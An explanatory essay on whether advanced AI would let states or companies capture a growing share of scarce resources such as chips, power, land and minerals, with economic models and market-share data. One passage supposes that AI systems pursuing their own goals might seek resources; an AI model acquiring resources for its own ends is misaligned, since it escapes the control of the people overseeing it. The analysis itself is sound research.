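# Advanced AI and the competition for scarce resources: who would take a growing share, and whether power would concentrate

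## What the claim says and how to take it apart

Advanced AI is AI that can do most of the skilled work people now do, including scientific research. However capable it becomes, it will need chips and electricity to run, and any factories or mines it comes to direct will need land and ore. Some of these inputs are scarce resources, meaning that one party's use denies them to another and their supply cannot quickly grow to meet demand. Several researchers therefore expect that actors with the best AI would use it to take or keep a growing share of scarce resources, and that rivals would compete harder for the rest. The result would be power concentration, a rising share of economic, military or political control held by a few actors.

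Some specialists take the worry seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, includes the concentration of power and resources among its risk categories. According to one comment in it, if power and wealth become highly centralised, they will probably spread beyond the digital economy into every other sector, and into physical assets in particular. The comment gives no argument for this and doesn't explain how a lead in software would turn into ownership of mines, land or power stations. The usual explanation has several steps.

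### Four links

The claim joins four statements, each with a short name:

1. Scarcity: some resources that matter stay scarce even when AI makes labour and invention cheap.
2. Return: AI raises what an actor gains by controlling those resources.
3. Feedback: control of some of them helps the actor to get control of more.
4. Lasting power: a large enough share turns into power over other people, and the power persists.

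Any one of these can fail while the others hold. For example, the scarcity may end. Advanced chips and grid connections are bottlenecks, inputs whose supply takes years to expand. If chip factories catch up with demand in six years, an actor who cornered the supply holds an ordinary commodity from then on. Land and the sunlight reaching Earth are fixed resources, whose total nobody can expand, so their scarcity would not end this way.

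The argument for a higher return is that when AI makes labour plentiful, output depends on the scarce inputs that labour needs, so the owners of those inputs can charge more for them. Economists call this extra income a scarcity rent because it comes only from the limited supply of the input. The rent disappears if AI also finds a substitute, or gets the same result from a tenth of the material. A high price also does not by itself make an input worth controlling. For example, a company that can always buy electricity on an open market has little reason to own a power station.

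*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a familiar feedback loop. A firm with access to compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems, builds better models. Better models attract customers and developers, whose money pays for more infrastructure. A new entrant with a better product can break the loop, and so can a shortage. The curves in *AI Sovereignty* (2026) assume that a country's AI resources grow quickly, slow down as water, electricity and skilled labour become scarcer, and then level off, later if the country can draw on foreign supplies. These curves are hypotheses rather than measurements, but they illustrate how a limit on domestic resources can end the feedback at home while also giving a government a reason to look abroad.

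Lasting power is the link that people most often take for granted. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They define the extreme case by three components: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses it to disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched. Scarcity, return and feedback concern only the first component. A company could own most of the world's chips without disempowering a majority, as long as courts, tax authorities and foreign governments can still compel it to act against its wishes.

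A claim that depends on several likely steps can still be unlikely as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives scarcity an 80 percent chance, and gives each of the three later links an 80 percent chance if the ones before it hold. The chance that the whole chain holds is then about 41 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### More units, smaller share

An actor's resources can grow while its share of the total shrinks. If it goes from 20 units out of 100 to 50 units out of 300, it has two and a half times as much as before, but its share has fallen from 20 percent to about 17. The amount determines what the actor can build or run, while the share affects what it can do against the wishes of everyone else, because advantage is relative. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of the race to superintelligent AI, bases its treatment of military strength on the same point.

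Anyone who gets more of a fixed resource, such as land, also gets a larger share of the total, but the supply of a bottleneck resource can grow, so holders often gain more of it without gaining a larger share. A company that has doubled its data centres may not have increased its share, and we can't tell without knowing the total. The share also depends on which total we use. The same company could hold half of this year's output of a chip and a twentieth of all the chips in use.

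### Who would gain a share, and how

States, companies and AI systems are the three kinds of actor in this literature. States can tax, legislate and fight. Companies mostly have to buy resources, and they hold them under some state's law. AI systems pursuing their own goals might also seek resources, because resources help with almost any goal.

The most ordinary way to gain a share is to outbid others. High fixed costs favour firms that can reserve scarce capacity years in advance, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, and research groups that can't afford to do this may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the leading models.

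One economy outgrows the others when it expands faster than they do until they make up a small part of the total, even though they may be richer than they have ever been. It does not need to buy anything from a rival to do this. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this route in its essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) because a country could follow it without aggression or breaking any international norm.

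Excluding others means denying them a resource or a technology. Export controls on AI chips are the present-day case.

Actors can also gain resources by force. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of Russia, which grew from a modest tsardom in the mid-1500s to an empire with fifty times the territory by 1900, partly through better military technology. Much of that land still underpins Russian power. Here, seizing a resource means taking it by force, coercion or first claim, and holding it means keeping others from what one already controls. For example, the first claimant to an unowned patch of the high seas seizes it without using force, and then has to hold it.

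In practice the methods overlap. Forethought sketches a company that automates AI research before anyone else, buys most of the world's compute while its lead lasts, lobbies for favourable rules or sabotages its rivals, and then builds machines that build more machines until it outproduces everyone else. Forethought calls this plausible but unlikely. It would require a near-monopoly on the best AI, very fast self-replicating industry and a government that never intervenes.

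### The claim as MacAskill and Moorhouse put it

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that AI able to replace human researchers would probably deliver a century of technological progress within a decade, and that robots and factories able to make more robots and factories would then expand industry very quickly. They argue that economic power could concentrate in such a period because most income would go to the owners of capital and land, and ownership of both is already more unequal than income. A small initial lead would also widen if growth were superexponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises as the economy gets larger.

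Their second argument is that a country or company at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into a lasting advantage. It might buy land or sign exclusive deals to secure rare earths, semiconductor materials or good sites for power generation before others recognise their importance. It could put solar farms on the high seas or in space, where the law is unclear and existing installations are hard to dislodge. It could also file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulation while it still has the influence. Others can learn the technology, but that would not give them a mine that someone else already owns. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that competition for newly valuable resources favours the least scrupulous, who are most willing to grab them, and puts pressure on the rest to follow.

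The suggestion about minerals and power sites depends on the buyer foreseeing their value better than sellers and rivals do. Suppose a site would be worth $10 million in an ordinary future and $100 million in a future with advanced AI (all the figures here are invented). If the market price reflects a 5 percent chance of the AI future, the site sells for about $14.5 million. A company that privately puts the chance at 50 percent values the site at $55 million, and expects to gain $40.5 million on every such site it can quietly buy. If sellers and rivals raise their estimate to 40 percent, the price rises to $46 million, the buyer's expected gain falls to $9 million, and the present owner gets the difference. So even if a site will be valuable, the AI leader won't necessarily get it cheaply. Where firms already reserve capacity years ahead, much of the gap in foresight has probably closed.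 It may still be wide for things that nobody trades yet.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubt that raw materials will soon limit growth. Humanity has used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper and aluminium, and they find it hard to name a rare and valuable mineral whose reserves ever ran out. This is compatible with the warning about minerals, because a metal can be plentiful in the Earth's crust and still scarce for the years it takes to open a mine. Those years may be enough for the claim to hold if whoever is ahead can use that lead to extend it. Their version of the claim therefore depends much more on timing and good sites than on exhaustion, so pointing to the abundance of copper does not refute it.

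Some of the dangers on their list don't depend on any scarce resource. However cheap copper became, a dictator with a loyal automated army and civil service would no longer need human supporters, who might desert him. Power could therefore still concentrate in other ways if the four-link chain breaks.

### Decisive advantage and structural tendency

The extreme end of the scale is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in 2014, meaning a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. An actor could also have such an advantage without using it. In *What is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom defined a separate term, "singleton", for a world order with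 a single decision-making agency at the top. States could in principle form one by treaty, without any of them ever having been able to dominate the others.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats the expectation of a decisive strategic advantage as part of a distinct doctrine, and cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could be enough to gain one. By the reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap*, however, superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation, which is a high bar.

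The claim about scarce resources does not require that anyone be able to dominate the world. If two governments and four companies ended up with nearly everything, power would be highly concentrated even though none of the six could dominate the world. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) offers a less demanding notion than domination, a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sceptics wrongly think that refuting world domination also refutes concentration, while some who worry about AI treat evidence of a rising share as if it showed domination.

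A structural tendency is an outcome that incentives and feedback produce from many starting points, without anyone having to intend it. The idea owes much to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which observes that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same even if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example, which historians still dispute, is the European railway system before 1914. Its interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so may have helped cause the war even though the trains ran as intended.

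In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells one story of runaway automation several times, changing who does what: managers automate first, or engineers do, or the banks adapt instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure to produce drives every version. This suggests a rough test for scenarios about resources, which is to replace the greediest company with a restrained one and see whether another firm takes its place. If none does, the outcome depended on that company. Critch's stories illustrate the idea well but are weak evidence for it, since he also chose the endings. Structural pressures can also be changed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, through which rival states changed them for a while.

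### Where the disagreement lies

Some people think leads compound, because a bigger economy or a better AI helps its owner pull further ahead. Others think leads erode as technology spreads through sale, copying, theft or independent work, a process called technological diffusion. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists espionage, independent discovery and proliferation as reasons why the winner may not take all. A third view is that the outcome depends on whether institutions such as regulators, courts and treaties work.

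The parts of this claim are more connected than they sound. In RAND's simulations, leads widened or closed depending on the strength of the feedback. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion, so whether a lead compounds depends partly on policy. Among companies, *AI and the Economy* (2026) finds that AI both strengthens incumbents and opens room for newcomers, and the result depends on which effect is stronger. Too little oversight may let excessive market concentration develop, but intervening is also difficult because some market power comes simply from a better product.

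The links are easiest to test in nearly the order the claim puts them. Scarcity comes first, because the other links depend on some important resource staying scarce. This step also covers who holds the scarce inputs today, since any growth in share starts from there. Next is feedback, or whether an early lead grows or fades. The return to control can then be tested by looking at behavior: whether actors gain more by taking a resource than by buying it, when rivals hoard, race or strike first, what AI agents do when supplies run short, and how actors treat resources that no one owns. The last link is lasting power, which depends on whether and how a large share becomes political control.

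## Deciding which resources will stay scarce

Two questions help show how long a resource will stay scarce. If its price doubled today, how much more of the resource would there be in one, five and twenty years? And what would buyers use in the meantime?

| Resource | Class | How supply grows | What could substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Bottleneck | New factories and chipmaking machines, over years | Leaner software, or more chips of an older type |
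| Memory | Bottleneck | New production lines, over years | AI models that need less memory |
| Grid connections | Bottleneck | New lines, substations and permits, over years | Generators on site, or a move to a place with spare power |
| Refined minerals | Bottleneck | New mines and refineries, over years | Recycling, or other metals |
| Land | Fixed | It doesn't | Taller buildings or remote sites, unless the location itself matters |
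| Mineral deposits | Fixed | It doesn't, though explorers find more of what exists | Poorer ores, recycling, or other metals |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | Fixed | It doesn't | Better panels, nuclear power, perhaps one day collectors in space |
| Goods that confer rank | Scarce by definition | It can't | A different contest |

A resource that was once fixed can become reproducible. During the industrial age economists treated labour as fixed, because raising people takes so long. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines gradually learn to do every human task, so that a factory can in effect produce labour. They consider chips and the equipment that makes them the likely bottlenecks in the short term. Compute could earn very high returns for a while, perhaps a long while, and after that no more than any other capital. They still count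 the raw materials in chips as fixed, along with land, space and solar radiation.

Minerals appear twice in the table for this reason. The Earth's crust contains a fixed amount of each rare earth element, but chipmakers buy refined metal, and a shortage of refineries ends when somebody builds more. A forecast that "minerals" will stay scarce is hard to judge until the forecaster says whether the shortage will be in deposits or in refining.

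A scarce resource whose supply can grow stays scarce unless supply outgrows demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that buyers want 100 units of a chip this year at the going price and factories make 80. If output grows by 40 percent a year and demand by 25 percent, the shortage ends in the second year. If demand grows by 45 percent a year instead, the shortage never ends, even though the factories nearly double their output every two years. While such a boom lasts, the chip is about as scarce as a fixed resource would be.

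AI itself could shorten some of these waits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that fields that advance by reasoning or simulation would speed up most, while slow experiments and institutions with rigid schedules would hold others back. For example, the US drug regulator has to announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. By the same reasoning, AI might design a better substation in an afternoon, but the power company would still need planning permission to build it. The slowest step in any bottleneck is therefore the one to look for, and it may have little to do with engineering.

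The last row covers what economists call positional goods, such as the best address in a city. Nobody can make more of these, because buyers want to have what others lack. Ordinary inputs can become positional too. A government will eventually have enough compute for a particular task, but if it wants more compute than its rival, it will still want more after both have doubled their stock.

### The Simon and Ehrlich wager

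People have long disputed whether resources usually run short or substitutes are found, and the best-known test was a bet. The biologist Paul Ehrlich thought that population growth would soon deplete the planet's resources and raise their prices. The economist Julian Simon thought that high prices would lead people to find new supplies and better methods, which would bring prices down again. In 1980 Simon let Ehrlich choose any raw materials, and Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. They staked $200 on each. If the inflation-adjusted prices were higher in September 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were lower, Ehrlich would. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.

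Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* puts the average fall in prices at 36 percent, not the 58 percent that people sometimes infer from the payment. Inflation almost certainly explains the difference, since 36 percent of $1,000 is $360 in 1980 dollars, or about $570 in 1990 dollars.

The Adam Smith Institute's *A little detail about the Simon Ehrlich bet* attributes the fall in copper's price to a new method of extracting the metal rather than to general principles about substitution. But a new extraction method is the kind of response that Simon predicted.

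Later critics asked whether Simon had just picked a good decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61 percent of them, with an average gain of 10.5 percent. He would have won 59 percent of the 25-year periods. The actual decade was one of the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treat the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold Ehrlich's metals in the hope of a lower price. They conclude that if Ehrlich had built his portfolio carefully, he should have won more often than not.

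Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) looks at each metal separately, one decade at a time, and finds a roughly even split between Simon and Ehrlich. It still concludes in Simon's favor, because the five metals' prices are close to their 1900 levels, while the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. On this view, ten years was too short a test, because wars, recessions and speculation move prices far more over a decade than depletion does.

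These findings conflict less than they seem to. The bet put equal money on each metal, and a price can rise by more than 100 percent but can't fall by more than that. If $200 goes into each of two metals, and one doubles in price while the other halves, the $400 becomes $500. Ehrlich wins by 25 percent even though prices have no upward trend. The ten-year periods also overlap, so the 98 that Kiel and colleagues counted contain only about ten separate decades. Even at face value, their average gain over 25 years is 13.8 percent, or about half a percent a year, which is too slow to suggest the exhaustion Ehrlich expected.

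The end date matters too. In *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, Kirchner reports that only copper and chromium cost more in 2024 than in 1980 after adjusting for inflation, though his data leave out tungsten. He also reports that if the bet had started in 1900, only copper and nickel would have been cheaper.

The long record is good evidence against forecasts that AI will make us run out of metal. It is weaker evidence about the next ten years, when a temporary shortage could matter most. The bet also covered only refined metals, which miners and refiners can produce more of when prices are high, so it is not evidence about land.

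### Fixed factors once machines do the work

Growth economists have studied what happens to the owners of a fixed input, or "fixed factor", when machines can replace workers. Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, treat machine labour as a perfect substitute for human labour. In their model, adding one machine worker raises output by what the machine earns. It also lowers human wages slightly, and the owners of the input that labour works with, whether capital or land, gain exactly what human workers lose. If that input is capital, people can build more of it, and if they do so fast enough, wages need not fall at all. Landowners keep their gain because nobody can build more land.

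In an invented economy, output is the square root of the product of labour and land. With 100 people and 100 units of land, output is 100, and in a competitive market labour and land each earn half. Adding 300 machine workers doubles output to 200, and the landowners' income rises from 50 to 100. The other 100 is split equally among 400 workers, so the 100 people earn 25 in total, down from 50, and the owners of the machines receive 75.

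The landowners are twice as rich, but their share of output is still one half, because the formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, keeps that share constant. If land were harder to replace than the formula assumes, its share would rise as output grew, and it would fall if land were easier to replace. Whether the holders of fixed resources would take a growing share therefore depends on how easily other inputs can replace those resources, and a Cobb-Douglas model fixes that by assumption.

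Korinek and Suh make the same assumption, with a tenth of output going to a fixed factor they call "minerals or matter". They simulate an economy that automates a constant fraction of tasks each period. Wages in this scenario would rise forever without the fixed factor, but with it they peak after about 10 years, and after about 25 years a worker earns no more than a unit of capital. This happens because each additional machine has less of the fixed factor to work with and so adds less to output. Eventually a new machine earns only enough to cover wear and persuade people to save for it, so people invest only to replace worn-out machines. Output then levels off, and so does the rent on the fixed factor.

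That simulation holds technology constant. In a separate version, machines also do the research, and invention raises the returns to every factor, including wages, without limit. Korinek and Suh expect fixed factors to slow such an economy eventually, but they did not model both effects together. The theory therefore does not settle the dispute between Simon and Ehrlich over whether invention outruns scarcity. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) suggest in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI tends to save resources as well as labour. If they are right, demand for some fixed inputs could grow more slowly than output.

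Owners may not keep all of the rent either, because governments may tax it. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, distinguish rent from the normal return to capital, which is what an investor needs to invest at all. A tax on the normal return discourages investment, whereas a tax on the rent of unimproved land does not, because the land is there whatever the tax. They also count spectrum rights and unique datasets as fixed factors, and expect taxes on all of these to become more valuable as income from labour shrinks. They warn that rent is hard to identify, since a very high profit may only be the reward for a risk that paid off. A successful chip designer's large profits, for example, aren't proof of a scarcity rent.

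### When scarcity rent rises

Korinek and his co-authors model production, whereas Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, looks at what people buy. Song shows that when automation makes software and manufactured goods cheap, people have more left to bid up the price of land and other things in fixed supply only if they spend less on those goods. The usual argument assumes that they do.

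The model has three goods. The first is an automated good whose unit cost, q, falls as AI improves. The second is a good in fixed supply, such as land, with price p and quantity S. The third is the "numeraire", the resource that serves as money in the model. People start with a total of M of it, which they either turn into automated goods or consume directly. The numbers β (beta) and γ (gamma) measure how strongly people want the fixed good and the numeraire, respectively.

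The preferences have a form that makes everyone spend β/γ times as much on the fixed good as on the numeraire they consume, whatever the prices. Adding up over all buyers, total spending on the fixed good is β/γ times the numeraire that people consume directly. If they buy a quantity X of automated goods, making those goods uses up qX, so M − qX is left to consume. Therefore

pS = (β/γ) × (M − qX).

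The left side is the total scarcity rent. With M unchanged, it rises only if automation lowers qX, the total real spending on automated goods.

Let β and γ both equal 1, M equal 100 and S equal 10. At first the automated good costs 1 per unit and people buy 40 units. They spend 40, which leaves 60, so the price of the fixed good is 6. Then AI cuts the unit cost of the automated good to 0.1. If people buy 100 units, they spend 10, and the price of the fixed good rises to 9. If they buy 400 units, they still spend 40, and the price stays at 6. If they buy 600 units, they spend 60, and the price falls to 4.

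Which case occurs depends on how quickly people lose interest in additional automated goods. Song measures this by the curvature of their preferences, which is higher when the value of each additional unit falls faster. In a simulation where productivity rises 100,000-fold, the price of the fixed good rises from about 2.8 to 9.9 when curvature is 1.8, stays at 3.3 when it is 1, and falls from about 3.8 to almost nothing when it is 0.6. The same improvement in AI can therefore make landowners much richer or leave them with almost no rent.

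The paper is a single-author preprint that uses no real-world data, and its author drafted it with extensive help from generative AI. According to its statement on AI use, the proofs still needed a final human check. The algebra behind the rent formula is correct and short enough to redo by hand, and the simulated prices follow from the model's equations, but neither fact shows whether the assumptions describe a real economy.

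The assumption most likely to fail here is that M stays constant, because M would grow in the rapid industrial expansion that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. If M doubled to 200 while spending on automated goods rose from 40 to 60, the price of the fixed good would rise from 6 to 14. The formula would still hold, but someone looking only at spending on automated goods would have predicted a fall. The model also assumes that producers compete. A company with market power can keep its price well above cost, so its customers would save less, and part of what they paid would be profit.

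### Fixed compute and capped compute

Song shows that even if the world had a fixed number of chips, whether their owners would collect a rent forever would depend on what the chips limit.

In the first case, compute is one input among several, and demand for the output has stopped growing. Suppose, in an invented example that fits Song's equations, that the world wants 100 units of AI services and that half the production cost goes to the owners of a fixed stock of 100 chips, who earn 100 at the start. When productivity rises tenfold, the other inputs needed for the same services cost 1 instead of 100. The chip owners earn as much as the other inputs cost, so their income also falls to 1. There are still 100 chips, but they now provide more than enough capacity for what people want.

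The second case has a hard cap on throughput, the amount of AI services that can be produced per day. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the cap is 100 tasks, buyers will pay $5 for the last of them, and each task costs $3 to run. Whoever owns the right to serve those tasks collects a rent of $2 on each, or $200 in all. If better technology cuts the running cost to 10 cents, buyers still compete for the same 100 tasks, so the price stays at $5 and the total rent rises to $490.

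Few real limits are caps of this kind. A power line isn't one, because chips that do ten times as much work per unit of electricity raise the throughput behind it tenfold. A legal quota on the number of tasks would come closer. The first case requires demand to stop growing. If buyers respond to better AI by wanting proportionally more of it, spending stays up and the chips keep their rent. An arms race could have this effect, since a rival's purchases create new demand. Song makes a similar point about status, which can keep people competing after they have all they can use.

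Korinek and Suh also expect compute to lose its exceptional returns, but for a different reason: people will build more of it. An actor who corners the supply of chips therefore risks both that other producers will expand and that the chips will become so productive that nobody needs to pay much for them.

### Who gets to use the fixed good

In Song's model, once spending on automated goods has settled, the share of the fixed good that each person can use is a weighted average of two other shares. The first is the person's share of all purchasing power, after paying for automated goods and before counting rent from the fixed good. The second is the person's share in the ownership of the fixed good. The two count equally when β and γ are equal. In that case, someone with 40 percent of the purchasing power and no land can use 20 percent of the land, and someone with 40 percent of both can use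 40 percent.

So the effect of redistributing land depends on whether the people who hold most of the land also hold most of the purchasing power. Suppose one household has 70 percent of the purchasing power and 30 percent of the land, and a second has the reverse. Each ends up using half of the land. If a reform splits the land equally, the first household's share of use rises to 60 percent and the second's falls to 40, because land was the second household's only advantage. If the first household had started with 70 percent of both, the same reform would have cut its share from 70 percent to 60.

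For AI, this suggests watching whether the companies that earn the most also acquire land, power sites and other fixed assets, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. If other owners keep these assets, those owners receive much of what the AI companies pay, which partly offsets the companies' advantage. But the model covers only who can afford to use a resource. An owner can also refuse to sell, or use the asset for political leverage, and Song notes that ownership may give this kind of control even when it brings in no rent.

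### Inferring abundance from a low unit price

A steep fall in the price of an AI service doesn't mean that scarcity is ending, though people often assume it does. If the price falls by 90 percent and people then use twenty times as much of the service, they spend twice as much on it as before, and the sector needs more chips and electricity unless efficiency has improved as quickly as use has grown. Similarly, the real price of copper is close to what it was in 1900, but the world now buys 40 times as much, so it spends roughly 40 times as much on copper.

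A low price can also hide a shortage. If a company charges nothing for its AI model but limits each user to a few requests a day, the service is free but still scarce. Song proposes a stricter test, under which an automated good is abundant only when the total cost of meeting demand for it approaches zero. Even when a good passes this test, other things may stay scarce, because people can use the money they save on it to bid for land.

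## Measuring who holds AI's scarce inputs

Once we know that an input is scarce, we can ask who holds it and whether their share is growing. The procedure is short:

1. Choose the input, preferably the one that limits output at the moment.
2. Choose the unit to count by: the owner, the operator, the host country, or the government with legal control.
3. Compute each holder's share at two dates, with the same definitions both times.
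4. Ask whether any change came from buying, building or excluding.

The limiting input changes over time. Epoch AI is a research organisation that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them. Its *Data Insights* reports that memory and packaging (the step that joins a processor to the memory beside it) limited AI chip production in 2025, not the processors themselves. A company that controlled the supply of processors that year would still have had to wait for memory and packaging.

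Who holds a given set of chips can depend on whether we count by owner, operator or host country. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns a data centre in Memphis called Colossus 1. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole site to its competitor Anthropic, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports. Counting by owner assigns the chips to xAI, while counting by operator, meaning here the company that decides what the chips compute, assigns them to Anthropic. Counting by host country assigns them to the United States, whose government has legal control over the site. If an American company built the same data centre abroad, both the US government and the host government could claim some legal control over it.

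The last step matters because the same rise in share can leave rivals in very different positions. Suppose the world has 100 data centres and one company owns 20 of them. If it buys 10 from rivals, its share rises to 30 percent and they have 70 left. If it builds 14 new ones instead, its share is about the same, but rivals still have all 80. If it gets 33 of its rivals' data centres shut down, its share is again about 30 percent, but they have only 47 left.

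### The Herfindahl index and Nvidia's share of AI chips

The Herfindahl index measures the concentration of a whole market by adding up the squares of every holder's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* lists shipments by five chip designers in the last quarter of 2025. It measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same total peak speed.

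| Designer | Shipped (thousand H100 equivalents) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960 | 65.6 | 4,298 |
| Google | 976 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Total | 4,515 | 100 | 4,823 |

An index of about 4,820 is close to that of a market with two equal firms. The index would be the same if Nvidia and Google swapped market shares, so testing whether a particular actor is gaining also requires tracking that actor's own share.

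Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83 percent by value in the first quarter of 2026. Voronoi put it at 66 percent one quarter earlier, but by computing power, so the two figures don't show that Nvidia's share rose. The two measures give very different results because Nvidia's chips are expensive. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values them at the price customers pay, but values Google's at the price Google pays its suppliers, since Google was until recently the only direct customer for its own chips.

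Assuming the mix of chips stayed the same between the quarters, the two figures are consistent if Nvidia's customers pay about 2.6 times as much per unit of computing power as the other designers' chips cost. That gap is plausible given Nvidia's margins. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* gives Nvidia's gross margin as about 75 percent in autumn 2026, so Nvidia sells its products for about four times what they cost it. The 83 percent is therefore credible as a share of spending, but it partly reflects Nvidia's profit margin and probably overstates Nvidia's share of new computing power.

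Visuals for Humans' *Who Owns the Future?* gives a still higher figure, 94 percent, which it attributes to a count of graphics processors. That count leaves out Nvidia's largest rival, Google, whose chips aren't graphics processors. Someone comparing the three figures in sequence could infer that Nvidia's share had collapsed and then recovered, when only the definition had changed. None of the figures can be compared with one from another date measured the same way, so they don't show whether Nvidia's global share is rising or falling. According to Tom's Hardware, its share in China has dropped below 60 percent as domestic chipmakers have grown, after US export controls limited what Nvidia could sell there.

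### Fabrication and memory

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the processors that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design. Stead and Hobbs estimate that it makes around 90 percent of the most advanced chips, a figure analysts often give. Epoch AI warns that this estimate may include an older generation of chips (7-nanometre). For the newer generations that AI needs, Epoch AI assumes a share between 85 and 95 percent.

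Epoch AI uses TSMC's revenue to estimate how many of these newer wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, the company produces. It then divides by TSMC's assumed 90 percent share to estimate world output, which rose from about 466,000 wafers in the first quarter of 2024 to 1.09 million in the last quarter of 2025. Because Epoch AI assumes the same share at both dates, the data show how fast supply grew but not whether competitors gained on TSMC.

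Packaging capacity has also grown quickly. TSMC could package 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The estimates Epoch AI collects for the end of 2026 range from 90,000 to 110,000. TSMC dominates packaging, but a buyer who reserved all of its 2024 capacity and none of the later additions would have held only slightly more than half of the total a year later.

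High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. The world market for it roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025. Visuals for Humans, citing a components distributor, puts the South Korean company SK Hynix's share at 62 percent for 2024–25. The source is weak and the figure covers only one period, so it can show that one supplier leads but not whether its share is growing.

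Better figures exist for DRAM, the working memory of computers, which includes high-bandwidth memory. Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* reports an estimate by the market researcher TrendForce that Samsung took 37.8 percent of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The report's growth rates imply a share of about 39.4 percent in the second quarter. Samsung's revenue rose by 19 percent between the two quarters, but its share fell because its competitors' revenue rose faster.

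### Installed compute

Stead and Hobbs also write that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI attributes that share to five companies, which are those three plus Meta and Oracle. It estimates that these large American data-centre operators, known as hyperscalers, owned 63 percent of AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 percent in the last quarter of 2025. It earlier summarised the change as a rise from about 60 percent to about two-thirds.

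Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A report on longform.social gives Epoch's estimates for four other companies: just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Google, Microsoft and Amazon therefore owned about 11 million of the world's 20 million, or 55 percent. Stead and Hobbs may have mistakenly used the figure for all five companies as the figure for three.

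Calculating the Herfindahl index requires every owner's share, and nobody has published a full list, but we can estimate a range. The five known shares contribute about 1,240 points. The remaining 29 percent would add almost nothing if it belonged to thousands of tiny owners, and at most about 140 points if no other owner is larger than Oracle. In that case, the index is between 1,240 and 1,380, the same as for seven or eight equal owners. Ownership of AI chips is much less concentrated than their supply.

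The hyperscalers raised their share by eight points, most of them by buying chips from Nvidia. Google mainly had its own designs built, and these make up almost 4 million of its 5 million. The share held by others fell from 37 to 29 percent, but total compute tripled in 2025 alone, so they ended the period with more than twice the compute they had at the start. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and their share had fallen, partly because export controls limited which chips they could buy. Epoch AI leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they can use somewhat more compute than its figures show.

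Ranking companies by the chips they use, rather than the chips they own, changes the order. OpenAI owns very little of its hardware, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, more than Oracle owned. Google DeepMind came next with 1.58 million, then Anthropic with 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory with 1 million and xAI with 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind may have been ahead of OpenAI.

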